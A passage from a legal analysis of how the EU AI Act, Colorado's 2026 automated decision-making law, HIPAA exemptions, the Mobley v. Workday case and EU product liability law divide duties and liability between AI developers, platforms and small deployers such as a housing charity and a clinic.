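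### Model developers, providers and component suppliers

Article 53 covers developers of general-purpose models, such as the one behind the charity's chatbot. A developer must give companies that build its model into their own systems enough documentation to understand what the model can and can't do, and to meet their own duties under the Act. It must keep this documentation up to date. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The European Commission's Q&A *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* mentions a voluntary code of practice that explains how developers can comply.

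Article 53 entitles the platform, but not its customers, to this information. If the platform's product is high-risk, other articles impose duties on its provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints Article 16, which lists these duties. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document it, build in automatic logging, make human oversight possible, and reach a suitable level of accuracy and security. It must also run a quality management system, assess whether the product complies before selling it, and correct faults afterwards. Article 13 requires the provider to give deployers instructions that state how accurate the system is and in which known circumstances it may cause harm.

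If the product isn't high-risk, the Act's high-risk rules don't require the platform to pass on what it learns from the model developer. For example, the platform may learn that the model handles dates poorly, but those rules don't require it to warn the charity.

Many providers of high-risk systems buy parts from other companies. Article 25(4) covers these suppliers, and the 2026 amendments added AI models to its list of parts. The European Commission's *Article 25*, the official amended text, requires the provider and the supplier to specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models must comply even when the model is open-source. The amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing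 the Act, may publish free template contract terms, which would help a small platform negotiate with a very large model developer.

### Deployers of high-risk systems

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 26, the main list of deployers' duties. The table applies that list, as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, to a small clinic and leaves out the rules for police and financial institutions.

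| Duty | What a small clinic would have to do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Take technical and organisational measures to use the system as the provider's instructions describe |
| Oversight | Assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
| Input data | Make sure that the data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Monitoring | Watch the system in the way the instructions describe, and pass relevant findings to the provider |
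| Suspected risk | Tell the supplier and the national authority without undue delay, and stop using the system |
| Serious incident | Tell the provider immediately, then any importer or distributor and the authority |
| Logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Staff | Tell workers and their representatives before using the system on them at work |
| People affected | Tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them |
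| Data protection | Use the provider's information in any data protection impact assessment it owes |
| Authorities | Cooperate with them; a public body must also register its use and avoid unregistered systems |

Several of these duties apply only as far as the deployer has control. The clinic is responsible for input data only to the extent that it controls that data, and it must keep only the logs it holds. If the logs of a high-risk system are on the platform's servers, Article 19 requires the platform to keep them for at least six months, so deleting them after thirty days would be a breach.

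Article 26 doesn't require deployers to measure accuracy or test for bias, the two tasks that small organisations are least able to do. Another amendment lets deployers process sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity, under strict conditions to look for bias, but explicitly doesn't require them to. The harder parts for a small clinic are finding competent overseers and recognising a risk that would require it to stop using the system. Staff assigned to oversee the system may still be unable to catch its errors.

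Following the list also depends on specific instructions. A clinic can compare ten triage decisions a week with a nurse's own, but an instruction to "monitor performance" doesn't tell it what to do. Because the provider writes the instructions, in practice it decides how much skill its customers will need.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using a high-risk system, some deployers must also assess how it could affect people's rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 27*, this duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone using AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. It applies only to Annex III systems, except those that manage critical infrastructure.

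A private charity or clinic may therefore have to carry out an assessment. Recital 96, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, links public services to tasks in the public interest and lists healthcare, social services and housing among its examples. A clinic that treats patients under a public contract very probably provides a public service. It is less certain whether a clinic that treats only paying patients does, because the recital refers to the kind of task rather than to who pays.

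The charity wouldn't have to do an assessment for its eviction chatbot, because the chatbot isn't high-risk. The charity probably would have to do one if it used AI to decide on the council's behalf who gets housing support. A clinic wouldn't need one for X-ray-reading software that is high-risk only as a medical device, but it might need one for an emergency triage system.

The assessment has six parts. The deployer describes the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will do so, which groups of people the system could affect, and what specific harm they could suffer. It also describes its human oversight and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. A clinic's manager could write most of this without technical help. The part on specific harm is harder because it depends on what the provider has disclosed about the system's weaknesses.

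The deployer sends the results of its fundamental rights impact assessment to the national authority on a standard form. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier assessment or on the provider's, so a platform with 500 client clinics could do much of the work once for all of them. The 2026 amendments also let deployers refer to, or copy from, a data protection assessment they have already written. The AI Office has to supply a questionnaire for the rights assessment, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a draft.

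### Duties that also cover ordinary chatbots

Articles 4 and 50 are more likely to affect the housing charity, and neither depends on a system being high-risk. Article 50, on transparency, has applied since 2 August 2026.

According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, a chatbot's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The notice must appear by the start of the first interaction. Small deployers could add a notice themselves, but many don't, and one built into the platform's software reaches the clients of every organisation that uses it.

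It seems more natural to say that the platform developed the chatbot and the charity configured it, but the charity could conceivably count as a provider itself, because it assembled the chatbot from its own leaflets and offers it under its own name. The classification matters little here, since the charity could meet the duty by adding one sentence to the greeting.

Deployers have their own duty to label deepfakes, such as a realistic video of a pastor giving a sermon he never gave. They must also label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. An AI-written guide to tenants' rights would probably need a label if a charity published it unread. It wouldn't need one if a housing adviser checked its substance and the charity took editorial responsibility for it. The European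 Commission says correcting the spelling doesn't count as review.

Providers must also put a machine-readable mark on AI-generated content, a duty that has covered older systems since 2 December 2026. A deployer that must visibly label content for the public can't rely on that hidden mark to do so.

The amended Article 4 requires providers and deployers to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. *AI literacy* means the skills and knowledge that people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers should take account of people's existing knowledge, the setting, and whom the system will affect, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy.

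An independent summary, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the original Article 4 already required organisations to ensure sufficient literacy only "to their best extent". The charity could reasonably start with a short session on the chatbot's known mistakes and what not to type into it. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

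### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer can take on all the duties of a provider of a high-risk AI system without writing any software. Article 25(1) gives three ways this can happen.

One way an organisation can take on a provider's duties is by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A care charity might do this by buying recruitment software and presenting it to applicants as its own. The Act allows the charity and the supplier to allocate the duties differently by contract. This helps customers with bargaining power, but small customers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

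A deployer also becomes a provider if it makes a *substantial modification* to a high-risk system. This means a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan when it assessed the system, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Using the settings that the provider offers shouldn't count as one, because the provider planned for them, and an organisation with no technical staff is unlikely to change anything else. If the model developer replaces the underlying model, the deployer doesn't become a provider, because it didn't make the change.

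The remaining way is to change the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. This is the greatest danger for small deployers, because typing a few sentences may be enough to do it. The Act doesn't say whether one improvised question counts as a change of purpose or only an ongoing arrangement does. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, and CERRE reported in June 2026 that the AI Office was working on guidelines about substantial modification and responsibilities along the supply chain.

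### A clinic that uses a general chatbot for triage

Suppose a private clinic has two doctors, a nurse and a receptionist who can't keep up with phone calls. The clinic subscribes to a general chatbot that the supplier markets for writing, searching and answering questions. The clinic then gives the chatbot a standing instruction to ask patients about their symptoms and sort the patients by whether they need an ambulance, need a doctor today or can wait.

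Before the instruction, the chatbot wasn't high-risk, because the supplier's materials didn't describe any use listed in Annex III. The annex does list emergency triage systems, and RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* reports that such systems "may qualify" as high-risk under the draft guidelines. A tool that only books routine appointments would be a different case, but this one decides who gets an ambulance. The clinic has very probably changed the chatbot's purpose and made itself the provider, even if the nurse checks every decision.

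From 2 December 2027, the clinic would have to meet all the provider obligations in Article 16, as well as its duties as a deployer. It would have to document a model it has never seen, show that the triage is accurate enough, and declare that the system complies. For most Annex III uses, the provider assesses compliance itself, so there may be no outside expert to catch the clinic's mistakes. The chatbot may also count as a medical device, in which case the clinic would have to follow the assessment procedure in medical device law.

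The clinic couldn't do this work because it has no technical staff to write the documentation and too few cases to measure a low error rate or compare groups of patients.

Meanwhile, the chatbot's supplier stops being the provider of that specific system. Under the amended Article 25(2), it must cooperate closely with the clinic and give it the information, technical access and help needed to comply. Where relevant, this includes:

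- technical documentation detailed enough to assess compliance with the provider's duties;
- the system's known limitations and the ways in which it fails;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The supplier can still protect its trade secrets, but it now risks a fine if it doesn't cooperate. The list of failures would be the most useful item to the clinic. If it showed, for example, that the chatbot underestimates chest pain in women, the doctors could understand that without technical training. The access for testing would be of little use unless the clinic hired someone to do the tests.

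However, the clinic would have no right under Article 25(2) to the documents, the list of failures or the access if the supplier has clearly specified that its system is "not to be changed into a high-risk AI system". The clinic would still be the provider, with the same duties. Suppliers of general chatbots can easily write such an exclusion, so most of them probably will.

The exclusion is sensible because, without it, any customer could impose expensive duties on a supplier by using the product in a way the supplier never offered. It also warns the clinic not to go ahead. The definition of intended purpose includes sales materials, which gives some protection against suppliers that exclude a use in the small print while advertising it elsewhere. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems under Article 6* notes that the description has to be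 consistent across all of a provider's materials. A supplier that showed its chatbot sorting patients at a medical trade fair would have trouble relying on its exclusion.

The clinic may have another argument, because the exclusion applies only to Article 25(2). Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company whose AI system or model it uses. The clinic is now such a provider, so on a literal reading the supplier would still have to make an agreement with it. The legislators probably did not mean Article 25(4) to restore what the exclusion removes. In practice, the supplier would probably tell the clinic to stop.

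A written exclusion also does little if the receptionist never reads it and the chatbot keeps sorting patients. The same amending law is stricter about AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent. If a system could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes, its provider must have reasonable technical safeguards against it. For triage, the supplier can end its duty to cooperate with a sentence in the documentation. Emergency triage is a foreseeable use of a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, and the supplier could make the software refuse it.

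The clinic would be much better off buying a product that its provider designed and assessed for triage. The clinic would then be a deployer, with the duties in Article 26 and possibly an impact assessment to complete. The provider would have to do the testing.

### Relief for small firms

The Act makes several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendments extended some of them to *small mid-caps*, companies that have outgrown that category. Most of these concessions make it easier to sell AI rather than to use it.

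| Concession | Small provider | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter form for technical documentation | Yes | Only if it becomes a provider |
| Quality management in proportion to size, with some parts simplified | Yes | Only if it becomes a provider |
| Priority access to the EU's regulatory sandbox, where firms test new systems under supervision | Yes | Rarely useful |
| Lower maximum fines | Yes | Yes, if it counts as an enterprise |
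| Questionnaire for the impact assessment | No | Yes, whatever its size |
| Public training and examples on AI literacy | Yes | Yes |

A small platform benefits from the first three concessions, and its customers may benefit indirectly if it passes on the savings or stays in business. Article 26 has no simplified version for small deployers. The clinic in the triage example would qualify for the shorter documentation form because it had become a provider, but this wouldn't help if it lacked the information to fill in the form.

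For most breaches by providers and deployers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small enterprises it is whichever is lower, so a charity that qualifies and has a turnover of €500,000 would face at most €15,000. This protection is valuable, but the Act takes its definition from an EU recommendation under which an organisation is an enterprise only if it engages in economic activity. A clinic that charges patients meets that test, but a charity that lives on donations and gives free advice may not, and its formal maximum would then be €15 million. No sensible authority would impose that, since penalties must be proportionate, but it is odd that the Act's wording gives the least protection to an organisation that earns nothing.

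The delay is probably the largest concession to small deployers, but it also disadvantages them by postponing the providers' duties. Until December 2027, a charity that buys recruitment software has no right under the Act's high-risk rules to proper instructions or accuracy figures.

### Criticism and defence of the split

The main defence of the Act's approach is that only the deployer knows the context. According to Recital 93, deployers are best placed to see how a system will be used, and can therefore identify risks that the provider didn't foresee. Reed and colleagues made a similar point about organisations at the end of the supply chain. This is a good defence of much of Articles 26 and 27, because the clinic knows which patients struggle with written questions and who can take over when the system fails, and no provider could find this out for thousands of customers.

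The defence is weaker where knowing the context isn't enough to judge the risk. Cobbe and colleagues argued that often nobody in an AI supply chain can see both the model and its use well enough to do so. For high-risk systems, the Act tries to solve this by requiring providers to give deployers information and deployers to report problems back. In the case of the triage chatbot, the exclusion can cut off the provider's information just when the clinic takes on the duties that depend on it.

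Legal scholars have concentrated on the impact assessment. In *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025) examine whether the assessment protects people adequately, especially vulnerable groups and people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. They argue that the 23 rights identified in the Act don't cover everything that AI could affect. This is a fair criticism of the assessment's scope, but a longer list would give the deployer more work. A nine-person charity would need a template that turned the list into questions about its own clients.

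*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public-sector deployers, which national authorities may exceed, whereas the duties on providers of high-risk systems are fully harmonised so that products can move freely across the EU. If this is right, a country worried about triage systems could demand more from the clinics that use them but not from the companies that make them. National reforms would then tend to add to the duties of the party with the least technical capacity.

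Laufer and colleagues' model gives a reason to worry about that tendency, since weak rules aimed only at the downstream company can reduce the upstream company's investment in safety. The Act avoids the worst version of this problem for high-risk systems because it regulates both sides and gives the provider the heavier duties. The problem is more serious for general tools, because a provider can keep its product out of the high-risk category by describing it in a certain way.

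The Act also does little in the eviction-deadline case. Under it, the tenant would know she was talking to AI, and the charity's staff would have had some training. But the Act wouldn't require the platform to test the chatbot on housing law or tell the charity about an update, and it leaves compensation to other laws. Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its purpose, so the category can exclude an ordinary information service whose mistakes cause people to lose their homes.

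## How Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer

Colorado's 2024 law on AI decisions required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination, and excused small deployers from some duties. In 2026, before that law took effect, the legislature replaced it with disclosure rules and a method for dividing fault. The new law doesn't exempt small deployers.

### From a duty of care to disclosure

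The 2024 Colorado AI Act covered AI that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by these systems. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments. Those with fewer than 50 employees could skip some duties if they met certain conditions.

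The legislature first postponed the Act to June 2026. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block it, mainly on free-speech grounds. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to delay enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the whole Act with *Senate Bill 26-189*. The Colorado General Assembly's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows final votes of 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House. The governor signed the law on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

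The privacy group EPIC criticised the change in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), which lists the duty of care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments among the protections that the legislature removed. The change spares most small deployers work they couldn't have done well. But developers, who are much better able to test for bias, no longer have an explicit duty of care either, as the law firm Goodwin notes in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*.

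EPIC thought the new law might make some or all of xAI's claims irrelevant. But in October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that the litigation was continuing.

The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The office published a draft on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two other consumer groups wanted stronger rules. The final rules may therefore differ from the drafts described here.

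### The tools the law covers

Colorado defines automated decision-making technology as software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other information for decisions about individuals. The main duties apply when its output materially influences a decision about someone's access to education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. To count as a material influence, the output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome.

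A deployer can't easily avoid these duties by having a person make the final decision. According to Crenshaw, the October draft presumes that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome was consistent with it. The deployer can rebut this by showing, for example, that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. The Chamber objects that this treats agreement with a tool as proof of reliance on it. The objection is logically fair, but people tend to follow automated advice, and an applicant can't prove what the decision-maker was thinking.

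The law covers any "person doing business in Colorado" that deploys such a tool, with no size threshold and no general exemption for charities. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), includes an example of an organisation that gives grants to home buyers on low and middle incomes. So the attorney general's office probably expects charities to comply.

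Colorado counts any company that sells or licenses a covered tool as a developer, so the platform is usually one. The company that trained the underlying model is also a developer if it designed or marketed the model as a component for these decisions, but not if the platform built the model into its tool without that company's knowledge.

The law wouldn't cover the eviction chatbot if the charity were in Colorado, because the chatbot gives information and decides nothing about the tenant. Goodwin also notes that the new law no longer covers decisions about legal services. A separate statute on chatbots starts on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to tell users that they are dealing with AI and bars them from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to licensed professional services (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*),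 but neither duty would correct a wrong deadline.

### What the developer must provide

Section 1702 requires a developer to give each deployer of its tool:

- a general statement of the tool's intended uses and its known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- the categories of data used to train it, as far as the developer knows them;
- its known limitations and risks, and the circumstances in which nobody should use it;
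- instructions for using it, monitoring it and having a person review its results;
- the information that the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices.

The documents must be reasonably understandable to a deployer. A developer can protect trade secrets, but must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for the notices.

The developer must also announce updates likely to change the results materially. It can use public release notes only if it also notifies each deployer directly. The office manager in the eviction example received no such notice.

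The word "known" weakens this list, because a developer that has never tested its tool for bias has no known bias to disclose. The 2024 Act's duty of care gave developers a reason to look for problems, whereas section 1702 requires them only to report what they have found.

Documents can also get lost between companies. The August draft would require a "midstream developer", a company that builds another company's covered technology into its own product, to obtain the earlier developer's documents and pass them on. This would help a charity that has a contract with the platform but none with the company whose technology the platform uses.

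Section 1702 applies only to uses for which the tool was marketed, configured, sold or licensed, or that meet similar criteria. A developer therefore has no duties under the section to a customer who uses the tool for a different purpose.

### What the deployer must tell people

A deployer must give clear notice before it uses a covered tool to influence a decision. Under section 1704, a prominent notice near the point of contact is enough, such as a sentence at the top of an application form. If the decision goes against the applicant, the deployer has thirty days to describe in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. It must also explain the applicant's rights and how she can find out the tool's name, version and developer, what personal data the tool used, and where that data came from.

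The deployer has to give the applicant only the details about the tool and the data that the developer supplied. This is fair to a charity that can't inspect its supplier's software. But if the developer supplies none, the applicant doesn't get those details, and she can't sue either the developer or the deployer for breaking the disclosure rules.

The limit doesn't apply to the plain-language description of the tool's role in the decision. Under the August draft, a deployer breaks the law if it can't explain how the tool influenced the decision or give the main reasons accurately. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also requires deployers to name each source of personal data, and presumes they know which sources their vendors used. The Chamber calls this infeasible for deployers with complicated supply chains. It is also unrealistic for a charity that sees only the score and not the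 databases behind it. Requiring the developer to supply a ready-made list would serve applicants better.

Section 1705 lets a rejected applicant correct factual errors in her data and ask for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the software's limitations and the main factors behind its output.

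The August draft lists seven factors that determine whether a review is commercially reasonable, including the deployer's size and capacity. But it presumes that a review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as the loss of housing. The deployer can then avoid the review only by proving that it would be technically or financially impossible or couldn't change the result.

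Most of this is feasible for a small organisation. If the software seems to have malfunctioned and the deployer can't correct it, the draft requires a person to consider the applicant's evidence afresh, without help from AI. A housing officer can do that by reading the application, the references and the applicant's explanation. Where feasible, the draft also calls for a reviewer who neither made the original decision nor reports to the person who did. A charity with nine employees may have no such person.

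Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules. Until 2030, the office must usually give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation, if correction is possible and the violation wasn't knowing or repeated. This gives a small deployer that forgot to post a notice time to fix the mistake. Enforcement may be limited, though, because the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

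### Who pays for discrimination

Section 1707 covers discrimination claims under existing state law. Both the developer and the deployer can be liable, and fault is divided between them according to how much each contributed to the violation. A developer is liable under this section only if the tool materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

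Unlike fixed shares, relative fault lets each party reduce what it owes by behaving better, and a party that did everything it should have might pay nothing. But the new law sets no standard of care for either party, so courts will have to decide what each should have done.

The law also restricts *indemnities*, contract terms by which one party agrees to bear another's losses or legal costs. Without this restriction, a platform found 80% at fault could use its standard terms to make the charity pay that 80%. Section 1707 voids an indemnity if it covers a party's liability for its own part in illegal discrimination. A platform can't promise to pay for the charity's own fault either. Insurance against these claims remains legal.

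Goodwin expects the ban to encourage both developers and deployers to test their tools. That is plausible for a platform with money to lose and staff who can run tests, but a nine-person charity can't run them, however much it wants to.

A party may also be unable to pay its share. Under *joint and several liability*, a claimant can collect the whole award from any one defendant. Goodwin reads the new law as ruling this out, but section 1707 only avoids creating such liability and leaves existing law in place. If a platform went bankrupt, that law would determine whether the charity had to cover the platform's share or the applicant lost it.

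Section 1707 doesn't help someone who is rejected because the software made an ordinary mistake, such as confusing her with another person. She can have the data corrected and ask for a review, but this law gives her no compensation. Product liability law still governs claims for physical injury.

### The same rejection with two different tools

Suppose a Colorado charity with nine employees rents out 40 flats at low rents and uses software to score applicants because it has far more of them than homes. One applicant has a long gap in her employment because of a disability. The software lowers her score for the gap, the manager sees the low score, and the charity rejects her. A court finds unlawful discrimination and awards her $50,000. The amounts and percentages in this example are invented.

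In one version, the charity uses a product that the platform sells for screening tenants. The platform must supply the documents listed in section 1702, and both it and the charity can be liable. If the platform knew that its tool penalised gaps caused by disability but didn't tell its customers, the court might put 80% of the fault on the platform and 20% on the charity, which should have read the application. The platform would owe $40,000 and the charity $10,000.

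If the platform had warned customers to ignore the score for anyone with a medical gap in employment, and the charity had used it anyway, their shares of fault might be reversed. Disclosure protects applicants if the deployer acts on it, and can reduce the developer's share of fault if the deployer ignores it. A clear warning next to the score on the screen would be more useful to a small charity than the same warning on page 30 of a manual.

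In the other version, the manager pastes the applications into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The chatbot company has never marketed it for screening, and the company's acceptable use policy forbids using the chatbot's output for such decisions.

Section 1701 excludes a chat tool from the law if nobody marketed, configured or intended it for use in a consequential decision and the tool has a policy that prohibits this use. On the better reading, the chatbot is a covered tool when the charity uses it to choose tenants, even if its developer met both conditions. The first condition covers the intentions of any "person", which includes the charity, and the manager intended to use the chatbot this way. If the developer's compliance were enough, a deployer could escape the notice rules by breaking the chatbot's terms.

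| Question | Product sold for screening | General chatbot that forbids screening |
|---|---|---|
| Must the developer supply documents and announce updates? | Yes | No |
| Must the charity give notice, explain the rejection and offer review? | Yes | Yes, on the better reading |
| What can the applicant learn about the tool? | Its name, version, developer and data, as far as the platform supplied them | Probably the chatbot's name and what the manager typed in |
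| Who is liable under section 1707? | Platform and charity, by relative fault | Charity alone |
| Can a contract make the charity cover the developer's liability? | Not for the developer's own part in discrimination | Probably yes |

With the chatbot, the charity owes the whole $50,000. Section 1707 exempts the developer from liability for uses it didn't intend or offer. It also lifts the ban on indemnities for those uses if the developer complied with section 1702. Since section 1702 requires nothing for a forbidden use, the chatbot company probably meets this condition automatically. If the applicant sued the company under some other law, the charity might also have to pay the company's legal costs.

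This result is harsh but reasonable, because the chatbot company never offered to screen tenants, and the charity could have read the applications itself or bought a product meant for the task. As in the EU, the developer can't rely on its policy if it promotes the forbidden use elsewhere, such as in a sales video that shows the chatbot ranking tenants.

The Colorado charity probably doesn't become a developer, because the law excludes organisations that develop and use a tool only internally. The clinic, by contrast, became a provider under the EU AI Act by using a general chatbot for triage. The charity avoids paperwork it couldn't complete, but nobody else is required to complete it.

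### Clinics covered by HIPAA

HIPAA, the federal law on the privacy and security of health information, covers most American clinics. If these clinics operate from a location in Colorado, section 1708 exempts them from sections 1701 to 1706, except for employment decisions. An exempt clinic that uses AI to choose which patients get appointments therefore has no duty under those sections to explain a refusal or offer human review.

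The clinic still has a few duties. It must give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, which it can include in its existing notice of patients' rights. If it uses a covered tool to decide who qualifies for financial help with medical bills, it must explain the tool's part in the decision, the types of information the tool relied on, and how patients can request corrections and, where applicable, a human review. The ordinary rules apply if the clinic uses AI to choose a receptionist.

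The list of exemptions doesn't include section 1707, so a clinic can still be liable for discrimination and share fault with the developer. The list does include section 1701, which defines the terms used in section 1707, so a clinic might argue that section 1707 can't apply without those definitions. This argument seems weak, because the legislature listed the exempt sections one by one and left out section 1707.

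The exemption may harm small clinics in one way, because it also covers the services they get from "business associates", outside companies that handle patient information for them. An AI vendor that is a business associate doesn't have to give the clinic the documents required by section 1702. A practice with two doctors could then face a discrimination claim over a tool whose known limitations it had no right to be told about under this law.

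### Vendors as employers' agents

A federal case in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, tests another way to hold the supplier liable. Workday sells software that employers use to manage recruitment and staff. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, claiming that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He claims the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

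In July 2024 the judge allowed Mobley to argue that Workday was the employers' *agent*, someone who acts on another's behalf. The judge reasoned that employers had handed Workday's software their traditional task of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. Federal employment law can make such an agent directly liable, so an applicant could sue the vendor without first suing every employer that used the software.

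The case was still undecided in June 2026, when the judge refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). These rulings let the case continue but don't establish that the software discriminated against anyone.

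If Mobley's argument succeeds, it will help people rejected by small employers, because the vendor has more money and controls the software. The employer could still be liable. But the argument depends on the employer having delegated the task to the vendor. It would be much weaker against a chatbot company whose policy forbade sorting job applications. It also concerns employment rather than housing.

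### Exemption by size or division by control

The case for exempting small deployers is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on them. A two-week impact assessment is a far greater burden for a charity with nine employees than for a company with 9,000. Yet headcount, like income, is a poor measure of technical capacity, as the Mobile Pathways example showed. It is also a poor measure of harm, since a rejected rental applicant loses the home regardless of the landlord's size.

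The effect of an exemption depends on which duties it removes. Excusing a charity from bias testing does applicants little harm, because the charity has too few cases for a meaningful test. Applicants lose much more if the charity doesn't have to give notices or offer human review. A small organisation can do both, and the platform can't easily do them because it doesn't make the decision. If 300 exempt landlords used the same tool and each rejected 50 people a year, 15,000 people a year would have no right to know that software had scored them, or to ask a person to look again.

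A person harmed by an exempt deployer would still have her ordinary discrimination claim, and the developer might still have duties. But if nobody tells her software was involved, she may not know she has a claim, or that the developer exists. California's rules on automated decisions, which also start on 1 January 2027, have this gap. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*), and that law generally doesn't cover nonprofits.

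Dividing duties by what each party controls works better for the product sold for screening, because the platform documents the tool and the charity notifies applicants and reviews their cases. It would work better still if the platform also had to test the tool for bias. Easing a particular duty for small deployers, as the August draft does for human review, is also safer than exempting them altogether.

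However, dividing duties by control leaves the applicant poorly protected when the charity uses the general chatbot. The chatbot company could test the tool but has no duty to do so, while the charity is liable but can't test it and may be unable to pay. Section 1702 can apply when a developer learns that customers are using its tool for important decisions, but only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. A chatbot company could therefore know that hundreds of landlords were breaking its policy by using the chatbot to rank tenants, and still have no duty under section 1702 to warn them.

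## Product liability for faulty AI tools

The EU AI Act and Colorado's new law leave compensation for most ordinary software mistakes to other laws. One of these is product liability law, which makes companies pay for injuries caused by their defective products, even if they took every reasonable precaution. Lawmakers wrote it with physical goods in mind, and for decades lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The EU has settled this by legislation, while American courts are still deciding it case by case.

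### Liability without fault

Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the other side was careless. A client harmed by following advice from the charity's chatbot would have to find out how the platform tested it, what the model developer knew and what the charity's staff could have noticed. In a product liability claim, she doesn't have to show carelessness, but she does have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, compares the new position of software sellers in the EU to that of a kettle manufacturer.

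Strict liability for the product's maker suits cases where the deployer couldn't have found the defect. Under a negligence rule, a court that wants to compensate the client may be tempted to decide that the office manager should have spotted it. Strict liability reduces that temptation, because the client can claim from the maker without showing that anyone was negligent. The maker is also usually better placed to prevent the next defect.

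A product can cause harm without being defective, as a sharp knife can, and a bankrupt manufacturer can't pay compensation even if it is liable. The new EU law allows countries to run compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 product liability law. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market or enter service from that date. The products it lists include software, which according to its recitals includes AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. The charity's chatbot therefore qualifies even though the charity never installed it.

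The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for defects in that software, so the platform couldn't avoid liability by using a free model.

Another exclusion is more awkward for chatbots. The Product Liability Directive states in its recitals that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. Suppose a tenant's heating fails in January. She asks the charity's chatbot at night how to keep her flat warm, it suggests bringing a charcoal barbecue indoors, and she gets carbon monoxide poisoning. The platform could argue that she was harmed by information, as a reader might be by bad advice in a book.

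A judgment under the old law gives this argument some support. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

The chatbot's answer is probably different from the horseradish column, because the chatbot's software composed the advice about the barbecue when the tenant asked, whereas the newspaper only carried what someone had written. The recitals refer to software causing damage "through its execution", which describes this fairly well. If the chatbot had copied a dangerous sentence word for word from the charity's own leaflet, the platform's argument would be much stronger. Until a court decides, anyone who claims for harmful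 chatbot advice has to expect this dispute.

### Who has to pay

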